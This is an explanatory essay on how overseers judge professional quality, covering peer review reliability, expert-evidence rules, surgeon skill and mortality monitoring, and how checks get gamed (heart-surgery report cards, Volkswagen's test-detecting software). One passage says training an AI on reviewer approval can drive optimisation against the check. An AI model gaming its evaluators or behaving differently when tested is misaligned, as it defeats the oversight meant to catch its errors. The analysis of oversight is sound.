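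Official action is much rarer. By May 2016, journals had retracted 4,160 of the more than 24 million articles in the PubMed database, or 0.017%. In estimating the paperwork for its new rules, HHS assumed that 230 institutions a year would write an investigation report, and not every investigation ends in a finding of misconduct. These comparisons are loose, because many articles contain no photographs and HHS polices only the research it funds. But the rate of duplicated images was more than 200 times the rate of retraction, and Bik could not have spotted other kinds of misreporting, such as invented numbers or a picture taken from another paper.

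Later surveys have mostly found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies of subarachnoid hemorrhage* (2025) reports that 40% of articles on animal studies of this type of stroke had image problems, and that publishers corrected few of them. It also cites rates of 6.1% in one journal, 16% in another, more than 25% in a third, and 19% in animal research on depression. None of these figures describes science as a whole, since researchers may choose to screen a field because it already looks suspicious.

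Checking images before publication seems to help. The *Journal of Cell Biology* began inspecting all its manuscripts early, and Bik and colleagues' survey found duplicated images in only 0.3% of its papers, compared with 12.4% at the worst journal. Its authors may also have been more careful to begin with. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (2025) explains that the American Society for Microbiology has since adopted screening software for its journals, partly because paper mills, which sell fake papers, are known to reuse published images.

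### Scoring the same grant application

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, relies on scientists to score applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied this process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers on an application's quality, in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed.

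According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. One reviewer might list four weaknesses and still call an application excellent, while another might list two and call it mediocre.

Discussion made grant reviewers on the same panel agree more, but different panels still disagreed. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement with a statistic similar to kappa. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but -0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance. A funder who saw only one panel would take its members' agreement as a sign that they were right.

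Using more reviewers would make scores more reliable, but it would take many of them. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, had 412 scientists each score three of 48 applications. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers, the usual number, has a reliability of 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because they can count publications and past grants. Counting these is a reliable way to score applicants, but it is little help in judging whether the new idea is good.

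All the applications in both experiments eventually won funding, half of them only after revision. That makes agreement look worse than it is across everything NIH receives. Reliability depends on how much the applications really differ (V), how much reviewers' scores for the same application vary (E) and the number of reviewers (n):

reliability = V / (V + E/n)

Suppose V is 1 and E is 2. Three reviewers then have a reliability of 0.6. If a researcher keeps only the strong applications, so that V drops to 0.1, the same three reviewers have a reliability of 0.13, although they are no worse at their job. These numbers are invented, but NIH reviewers do agree considerably more across the full range of applications. The experiments mainly show that reviewers can't tell excellent applications from good ones, which a funder with little money needs them to do.

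It isn't clear how to choose reviewers who would agree more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested whether disagreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects were small. Some disagreement may be unavoidable because grant reviewers have to guess the value of work that nobody has done yet, whereas a mathematician can check each step of a proof, including one made by AI.

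### Two committees at NeurIPS

Papers are easier to judge than proposals in this respect, because the work is finished. In each of two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

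| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

About half the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the conference had repeated its review. The choice was more arbitrary when committees were more selective. In 2021 one set of committees picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

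Allowing for chance, the committees in 2021 agreed about equally well on which papers to accept and which to reject. Their raw agreement was higher on rejections because they rejected most papers. When one committee rejected a paper, the other also did so 85% of the time, but each rejected about 77% of papers, so chance alone would have produced agreement on 77% of rejections and only 23% of acceptances. The same effect of chance probably explains much of a similar result in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016), where pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the best ones.

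Citations are better evidence that reviewers recognise weak work more easily than good work. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of the 414 papers accepted in 2014 and their citation counts seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to publication elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The better rejected papers may also have appeared in better-known journals, which attract more citations, and this could explain part of the difference.

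Other results from NeurIPS show that a minimum standard doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2021, reviewers could flag papers for possible ethical problems. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but both sets flagged only three of the same papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure what to flag. In two cases the committees also disagreed about whether a paper's flaw was fatal. Their agreement on whether to accept papers had a kappa of about 0.35, higher than the 0.24 for New York's doctors on negligence. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a vague minimum standard can be as hard to apply consistently as a ranking.

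### When scores predict success

The strongest evidence for grant review comes from a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which Science in the Classroom annotates in *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 and compared applicants in the same field and year with similar publication records, experience and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers had therefore noticed something about the applications that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

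This is compatible with the disagreement that Pier and colleagues found, because the effect is real but small. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. The 15% loss that goes with a score one standard deviation worse is about 43 citations, or roughly 0.075 standard deviations. An effect that small is clear in 137,215 grants but would be lost in the noise in 25. NIH's scores also usually combine several people's opinions, which reduces the noise.

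The scores may be informative only at the very top. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) cites a reanalysis of Li and Agha's work in which the best 2% of scores predicted success and those between 2% and 20% predicted almost nothing. Funders usually set their cutoff between 10% and 20%. Even the result for the top 2% might partly reflect fame, if famous scientists get both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha also found that the scores did little to screen out rarely cited papers, which seems to contradict Cortes and Lawrence. But Li and Agha studied only funded grants, so reviewers had already rejected most weak applications.

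Forscher and colleagues mention a more radical response, which is to draw lots among all proposals that are methodologically sound. A lottery makes sense where scores carry almost no information. But if reviewers can recognise the top 2%, a funder would do better to fund those first and draw lots among the rest.

### Judges and expert evidence

American federal courts used to decide whether to admit a scientist's testimony mainly by asking whether the method behind it was generally accepted in the field. This left the standard to the profession, as the custom rule does for doctors. The U.S. Supreme Court changed the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. No published study of human patients had shown that the drug caused such defects. The children's experts relied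 on animal studies, the drug's chemistry and their own unpublished reanalysis of earlier data.

The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer essential under the Federal Rules of Evidence. Before the jury hears an expert's testimony, the trial judge must instead decide whether the expert's method is reliable. No single factor is decisive, but the judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether the field accepts it.

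Two later cases widened the judge's role. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts cited studies in which infant mice had received massive doses. The Supreme Court said a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and told appeal courts to defer to the trial judge's decision. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert blamed a burst tyre on a defect after inspecting it by sight and touch. The Court extended the *Daubert* rule to engineers and other experts who aren't scientists.

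Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in *Daubert* that the rule might require judges to become "amateur scientists". The majority replied that judges could do the job because they would examine the method rather than the conclusion. Weak but admissible evidence would still face cross-examination and opposing experts. This reply is fairly convincing when the fault is a missing test or an unknown error rate, which a judge can discover by asking, but less so when a respectable method hides a subtle mistake. *Joiner* weakens it further, because a judge can hardly decide that a conclusion goes too far beyond the mouse studies without assessing the conclusion. Peer review also gives the judge limited help, since two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same paper.

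Some judges responded by leaving doubts about reliability to the jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group, reviewed more than 1,000 federal opinions from 2020, according to JD Supra's *The New Daubert Standard*. In 65% of them, the judge did not cite the required standard of proof, that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable. Some of those judges may have applied the standard without citing it.

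An amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, took effect on 1 December 2023. Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* describes two changes. Whoever calls the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafted the amendment, says that one aim was to reject court decisions that had left juries to weigh defects in reliability.

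The amendment stops judges from avoiding the question, though it does not make them better at science. In its proposed note, quoted in Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment*, the committee also warned forensic experts against claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" when their methods are subjective. A judge can recognise that claim without knowing how to compare fingerprints.

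## Measuring quality above the minimum

A surgeon who has never been sued, disciplined or reported for leaving a swab in a patient has met the minimum standards that courts, boards and hospitals apply. Two surgeons who meet these standards can still have very different patient outcomes. Other surgeons can see some of that difference by watching them operate. Death counts can also reveal it, but only with far more cases than most surgeons have. Patients seem to notice little of it.

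### Twenty surgeons on video

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit a representative video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, scored each video for technical skill from 1 to 5. The average scores ran from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then looked up the results of 10,343 patients in an audited register and adjusted them for each patient's risk.

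| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Further operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

All 20 were practising surgeons who had joined a statewide programme to improve care, so a licensing board would probably not look at them first. Yet for every 1,000 patients, the lowest-rated surgeons had about 93 more with complications than the highest-rated. An overseer who enforces only the minimum standard does nothing to reduce that harm.

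These raters did much better than the scientists who could not agree about grant applications, probably because they were judging finished work by surgeons who differed widely in skill, and because each average combined at least ten scores. Some raters were presumably less skilled than the best surgeons they scored, which is evidence against the idea that people can judge only those less skilled than themselves. But telling the top quarter from the bottom is easier than ranking surgeons of similar skill, and the comparison does not show whether the same raters could have told the best surgeon from the fifth best.

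It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to skill. According to *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, the lower-rated surgeons did about 53 bypasses a year and the higher-rated ones about 157, so the busier surgeons may also have had more practised teams. The difference in deaths is less certain than the other differences, because the rates are so low that the two groups together probably had fewer than ten deaths.

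The ratings don't seem to predict complications in other operations, or other outcomes, very well. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) found that ratings of a surgeon's bypass did not predict complications when the same surgeon did a different weight-loss operation. A 2014 letter to the journal that published the Michigan study, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, warned that bypass technique is fairly standard and that the result might not hold for operations with less standard techniques. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) found that the more skilful surgeons' bypass patients had not lost more weight after a year, so skill apparently made the operation safer but no more effective.

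### Why it takes 390 operations

Counting deaths requires no opinion about anyone's technique, which makes it attractive to an overseer who isn't a surgeon. Suppose an average surgeon loses 2% of patients and a poor one loses 4%. The overseer is willing to accuse 5% of average surgeons wrongly and wants to catch 80% of the poor ones. Statisticians call that second figure the *power* of the test. The number of operations she needs is

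n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

where 1.645 is the standard value for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 the one for 80% power. In 390 operations an average surgeon should have about 8 deaths and a poor one about 16, and the overseer would raise the alarm at 13.

In only 100 operations, the expected number of deaths is 2 for an average surgeon and 4 for a poor one, and chance can hide the difference. About one average surgeon in seven would have 4 or more deaths, and nearly a quarter of the poor ones would have 2 or fewer.

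Grading surgeons who are all acceptable is harder still. Distinguishing a death rate of 3% from one of 2% takes about 1,400 operations at the same error rates. So although a death count measures results along the whole scale, in practice it works best for finding surgeons with disastrous results.

Dimick and colleagues (2004) calculated how many cases a hospital needs to show that its death rate is twice the national average, for seven operations whose death rates had been proposed as measures of hospital quality. Heart bypass surgery required 219 cases, and 90% of hospitals that did the operation reached that number. Hip replacement, which few patients die from, required 2,668, and fewer than 1% of hospitals did that many. The share of hospitals with enough cases was 33% for operations inside the skull, 25% for children's heart surgery, 8% for repairs of the abdominal aorta, 2% for removing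 part of the pancreas and 1% for removing part of the oesophagus.

In June 2013 the NHS in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons, who have fewer cases than hospitals. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) describes a study by Kate Walker and colleagues of whether those rates could identify poor surgeons, defined as those with double the national death rate. Heart surgeons did around 100 operations a year, but bowel cancer surgeons typically did about 10, a tenth of the number needed to identify 60% of the poor ones. With three years of data, about three-quarters of heart and hip-fracture surgeons had enough cases, compared with 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of those who operated on the oesophagus or stomach.

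The published death rates for individual surgeons were bound to look reassuring, because few surgeons did enough operations for a high rate to show reliably. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, examined the figures for six procedures and found that all but one surgeon had an acceptable result. The typical colon cancer surgeon had done 55 operations in three years, and the national death rate was 3%. A surgeon whose true death rate was 9% would have had about a one-in-five chance of standing out. In thyroid surgery, where about one patient in 1,250 dies, a surgeon with five times the usual death rate might retire before anyone could detect it.

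A perfect record can also mislead. MDedge reports on American research, presented by Justin Dimick, into hospitals that had recorded no deaths from a particular operation. These hospitals had done fewer operations than others, and for most types of operation their later death rates were similar to those elsewhere. For pancreatic cancer surgery, their later rate was higher, at 11.2% compared with 8.7% at other hospitals. A hospital that does ten such operations, each with an 8.7% risk of death, has a 40% chance of recording no deaths.

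### Counting something more common

Walker's co-author Jenny Neuburger recommended judging surgeons by outcomes that happen fairly often. In the Michigan figures, at the same error rates as before, it takes about 50 operations to tell a surgeon with a 14.5% complication rate from one with 5.2%, which is roughly a year's work for the lower-rated surgeons. Telling them apart by deaths (0.26% against 0.05%) would take more than 1,400 operations, or over 25 years. However, somebody has to decide what counts as a complication, which leaves more room for dispute than counting deaths. Michigan's register was audited by outsiders, and a hospital's own count of its complications would be less trustworthy.

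Another approach is to combine a hospital's deaths with other information. Dimick, Staiger and colleagues (2009), in *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital*, found that a measure based on deaths and caseload together strongly predicted hospitals' later performance in all six operations they studied, and did so better than either alone. A simple version of the idea is

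estimated rate = w × the hospital's own rate + (1 − w) × the usual rate for hospitals with that caseload

where w is close to 1 for a hospital with thousands of cases and close to 0 for one with a handful. Suppose a small hospital has lost one patient in ten, and similar hospitals lose 6%. If w is 0.1, the estimate is 6.4%.

That estimate is sensible for a patient choosing where to go, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone because nine-tenths of it comes from other hospitals' results. At a hospital that performs few operations, an excellent surgeon gets much the same estimate as a bad surgeon.

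### A running score

An overseer who waits for 390 operations may let a poor surgeon carry on for years. But if she repeats the test every month, each repeat is another chance to mistake an average surgeon's bad run for incompetence. Armaments makers had the same problem on their production lines in the Second World War, and the sequential tests developed for them add up the evidence case by case.

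After each operation, the overseer asks how much likelier the result would be from a surgeon with a 4% death rate than from one with 2%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score:

death: ln(0.04 / 0.02) = +0.693

survival: ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.021

alarm: ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77

The alarm level comes from the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate as before. One death raises the score about as much as 34 survivals lower it. Seven deaths in the first 100 operations would set off the alarm, as would 13 in the first 300. If the overseer also stops monitoring and clears the surgeon when the score drops to about −1.56, reaching a decision about a poor surgeon will take roughly 240 operations on average instead of 390.

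For permanent monitoring, overseers often use a variant called a *CUSUM*, in which the score never falls below zero. Otherwise a surgeon could build up credit over ten good years and then deteriorate for a long time before the score rose enough to trigger an alarm. The drawback is that even an average surgeon will eventually trigger one, so the overseer has to decide how often she can accept a false alarm.

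The score can also account for how ill each patient was. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, describes a version in which the overseer looks for a doubling of each patient's odds of dying. A death adds 0.67 to the score if the patient's risk was 2%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. If a patient with a 50% risk survives, the score falls by 0.41. This protects surgeons who take high-risk patients from unfair blame, provided that the risk estimates are right.

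### Bristol and Shipman

In 2003, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues applied a sequential test to the records of two British scandals. One was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies died after heart surgery between 1984 and 1995. The test could have raised an alarm there once the national register of heart operations for 1991 came out.

Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester who killed his patients with injections of diamorphine. By 2004, a public inquiry had identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. Spiegelhalter and Best write in *Shipman's statistical legacy* (2004) that the test could have identified him at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. About three-quarters of his victims died after 1985.

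They add that this was possible "only theoretically", because nobody collected death rates for family doctors. The analysis compared the death certificates Shipman signed for people who died at home or in his practice with those signed by other local doctors. Investigators could choose that comparison easily because they already knew what he had done, but an overseer in 1985 would have had to think of it without that knowledge.

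The inquiry also commissioned a trial of the method on 1,009 family doctors, using routine data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve of them, including Shipman, crossed the alarm line in the version that Spiegelhalter and Best present. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. The trial's original report, *Following Shipman* (2003), gives 33 doctors, probably because the researchers set the line differently. It attributes most of the additional alarms to poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices. In both versions, someone had to investigate to distinguish Shipman, who had murdered patients, from doctors whose patients were elderly.

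The test does well with better data and large caseloads. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes running it on 23,020 admissions for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts. The test raised six alerts in 83 hospital-years, compared with five high death rates in the state's own annual reports.

Spiegelhalter (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, told a later inquiry that hospitals cannot be left to decide when to act on such figures, because units are capable of "considerable self-deception about emerging problems". Children's intensive care units in Britain still use the method. England's health regulator had a system that monitored thousands of death rates from 2007. The regulator paused it when Covid arrived, and as far as Spiegelhalter knew, it had not restarted by January 2024.

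### An alarm for maternity units

England has since introduced continuous monitoring of every maternity service, which NHS England announced in *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025). The system counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to term, and looks for rates that are double the national rate. When a unit reaches that threshold, its leaders must complete a safety check within eight working days.

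According to NHS England's *Annex 4*, an average unit will cross the amber line by chance about once in every 20 periods, and the red line once in 100. If those periods are months, 100 average units would produce about five amber signals and one red signal every month. If only one or two units really are in trouble, most signals will be false. NHS England therefore misreads its own method when it describes an amber signal as 95% confidence that the increase is real, and a red one as 99%.

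A rise in deaths can also be hard to interpret. Eight babies died in the Countess of Chester Hospital's neonatal unit in 2015, after one to three deaths a year since 2010. According to The Independent, Spiegelhalter told the inquiry into events at the hospital that this deserved a local investigation, but that with about 150 such units in the country, he would expect one rise of that size a year by chance alone.

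False alarms do little damage if everyone treats a signal as a reason to look. NHS England's *Annex 5* makes this point and compares the system to a smoke alarm. It says the system doesn't adjust for deprivation or ethnicity because doing so might hide real failures of care. The system also doesn't adjust for congenital anomalies (defects present from birth), because babies who have them can also receive poor care during labour. Hospitals that combine newborn intensive care with heart surgery may therefore trigger signals more often, since they look after babies whose anomalies carry a high risk of death.

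According to the announcement, the system would also have signalled at four hospital trusts that later had serious incidents, including East Kent and Nottingham. Judging that result requires knowing how many trusts without such incidents would have signalled too. The follow-up may be weaker than the statistics, because the unit's own leaders carry out the check. Only a red signal brings in a peer reviewer, so an amber one leaves some room for the self-deception Spiegelhalter described.

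### What patients notice

Patients are the only overseers present at every appointment, but a Swiss experiment suggests that this gives them little protection. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, the economists Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. The dentist recommended treatment in 28% of the visits. The researchers could recognise this as overtreatment because they knew the state of the patient's teeth. A real patient would have had a filling without knowing it was unnecessary, felt fine and perhaps recommended the dentist to friends.

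A second opinion helps somewhat. If dentists make this mistake independently, a patient wrongly told that she needs a filling has a 72% chance that the next dentist will disagree. But she still can't tell whether the first dentist invented the problem or the second missed it. Dentists with spare capacity recommended unnecessary treatment more often, so a long waiting list is a mildly good sign, though patients are more likely to see it as a nuisance.

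Patients' ratings seem to be a poor guide to technical quality. In a 2006 study, John Chang and colleagues compared 236 frail older Americans' ratings of their care with its technical quality, as shown in their medical records. They found no association, though patients gave higher ratings to doctors who communicated well.

The weight-loss surgeons provide a more direct test, since their peers had already scored their skill. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a review, reports that Scally and colleagues found no significant link between skill and any outcome they measured in 3,631 patients, including patient satisfaction. *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success*, a news report in The University Record, does say that skill "may influence" satisfaction ratings. Even if it does, a patient who spends a week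 back in hospital with an infection will probably notice that without being able to judge the stitching. Patients have also usually had only one such operation, so they can't compare surgeons.

Patients can report things that death registers don't record, such as whether the doctor listened or explained the risks. Both matter in their own right, and under *Montgomery* explaining the risks is a legal duty. But an overseer who wants to know how well a surgeon operates would learn more by having ten colleagues assess a video of the surgeon operating than by asking patients.

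## When professionals work to beat the check

Each of the Michigan weight-loss surgeons chose which video of their own operations other surgeons would score. They had no obvious reason to cheat, because the scores were for research. But if a surgeon's licence depended on the score, he could film fifty operations and send in the neatest one. The raters would then learn much less about how he usually operates, even if they were as careful as before.

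*Direct optimization* means searching for work that passes the check, whether or not it is good. Doctors who practise defensive medicine do a little of it, and developers may cause a great deal of it when they train an AI system on reviewers' approval. The usual result is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The death rate among a surgeon's patients reflects skill as long as surgeons operate on whoever needs surgery. But surgeons can also lower the rate by choosing healthier patients, and the more they do that, the less it reflects skill.

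### Carelessness, gaming and blind spots

Suppose a hospital judges surgeons by how many patients die within thirty days of an operation. A careless surgeon doesn't think about the count, so his mistakes show up in it sooner or later. A surgeon who games the measure turns away patients who look likely to die, though he may operate well and never lie. A surgeon who studies the gaps in the oversight notices the thirty-day limit and keeps a dying patient on a ventilator until day 31.

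More data will expose a careless surgeon. To catch one who games the measure, the overseer has to follow the patients he refused as well as the ones he treated. No amount of data on thirty-day deaths will catch a surgeon who keeps patients on a ventilator past day thirty so that their deaths aren't counted.

The difference also shows up in numbers. Suppose a check stops 95% of bad work and lets 5% through. If 50 careless experts each submit one bad piece of work, two or three pieces will pass. Now suppose one person submits 50 bad pieces, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, and nobody punishes him for the failures. The chance that at least one passes is

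1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

On average, two or three bad pieces pass in both cases. But the cheat may need only one approval to sell a product for years, and his chances of getting it are better than even after 14 attempts. Even if the check stopped 99% of bad work, he would have a 39% chance of getting an approval in 50 attempts.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Someone who sends identical work to the same reviewer will probably fail every time for the same reason, while someone who learns from each rejection will do better than the formula predicts. Someone who already knows what the reviewer misses needs only one attempt. The 95% figure describes how the check performs on ordinary bad work, and it may not hold for work designed to get past the check.

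### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon knows things about a patient that the data leave out. For example, two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes when one has a far worse case. A surgeon can therefore improve his adjusted rate by declining patients who are sicker than their records show.

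Suppose 100 patients each have a 1% risk of dying in surgery, and another 20, whose records look the same, have a 10% risk. If a surgeon operates on all of them, about three die, or 2.5%. If he turns the 20 away, about one of his patients dies and his death rate falls to 1%. But if a fifth of the patients he refused die without surgery, total deaths rise from about three to about five.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect among all older Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can't easily choose these patients, since a heart attack is an emergency. The study compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

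They found that bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before, while heart-attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons did more bypasses after heart attacks, but only on the healthier patients. The sicker patients, who had been in hospital during the previous year, had fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to a bypass. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and they had more second heart attacks. In one version of the analysis, they also died more often.

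Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. The one benefit they found was that teaching hospitals treated more of the most seriously ill heart-attack patients. They warned that their data covered at most the first four years, when few surgeons would have had time to retrain or leave.

Other researchers reached more favorable conclusions. In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Older New Yorkers also became less likely to leave the state for the operation and more likely to have it after a heart attack.

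Dranove and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at patients who had surgery, and they attributed it to surgeons choosing healthier patients. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Peterson and colleagues' finding that New York's bypass patients were becoming riskier. But the two studies cover different years, and Peterson's data stop in the year New York first named individual surgeons, so surgeons may have started avoiding riskier patients later.

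Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. After the state first flagged a hospital for high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, a tenth of the average hospital's caseload. Nearly all were low-risk, and the number of high-risk patients did not fall. The flagged hospitals' adjusted death rate dropped by 1.2 percentage points within a year, from an average of 3.8% before the flag.

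Some of that drop may be due to chance, because a hospital is most likely to be flagged after an unusually bad year. The study also followed only patients who had surgery, and Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the patients who left the flagged hospitals had their operations elsewhere or not at all. Their results are evidence that bad hospitals improved, but they don't rule out the avoidance that Dranove's team found across the whole state.

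Surgeons' survey answers suggest that public report cards lead them to avoid high-risk patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 66% of New York's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome the state did not publish. The review calls risk aversion the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting. It is less certain whether the report cards did more harm than good overall. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that reviews mostly find a positive effect on patients' outcomes, but that the underlying studies vary widely.

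Surgeons seem to have responded to New York's ratings even though the intended audience paid the ratings little attention. Research by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, reported by MDedge, found that surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to stop practising, but that the ratings did not change hospitals' market share. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral* found that in 2011 the state's cardiologists still made little use of the ratings and rarely discussed them with patients.

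Some authorities have made the measure harder to game. They stopped counting heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, and Leivaditis and colleagues say doctors then became less reluctant to treat them. Dranove's team suggested reporting on everyone with a particular illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, so a surgeon could no longer improve the figures by refusing to operate.

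### Volkswagen's second set of instructions

Unlike the surgeons who avoided risky patients, Volkswagen broke the rules, and it relied on a weakness in how American regulators tested cars. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run while staying in place. The wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speed follows a fixed schedule, so a car's computer can tell the test from ordinary driving.

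According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software on certain diesel models turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers began planning this in about 2006, after realising that their new engine could not both satisfy customers and meet stricter American limits. Automotive Fleet reports that, according to prosecutors, staff disagreed about the project at a meeting, but the executive in charge let it continue.

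The scheme nearly led to its own discovery. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. DieselNet reports that Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the strain of driving on the road in test mode was causing the failures. Customers would have seen only a broken exhaust system.

Outsiders exposed the scheme by measuring the cars' emissions in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, in 2014. Their results led federal and Californian regulators to demand an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

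The researchers needed an instrument, a known limit and a car outside the laboratory, but they did not have to find the software or know how to design a diesel engine. Repeating the official test would have been useless, because the cars would have passed it every time.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* counts about 590,000 American cars, so the penalty was roughly $7,300 per car. How strongly a penalty that size deters depends on the chance of discovery. If the people responsible had put that chance at 5%, the expected penalty would have been about $365 per car.

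### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

Volkswagen fooled a test that regulators had designed. The companies that made the cladding and insulation on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, also had some control over what overseers saw. A fire there killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry first concluded that the outer walls broke building regulations because they did not adequately resist the spread of fire, then investigated how such materials came to be used.

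The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, cites "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers as one very significant cause. According to the report, as quoted by NZ Herald, they engaged in "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes" and misrepresented test data.

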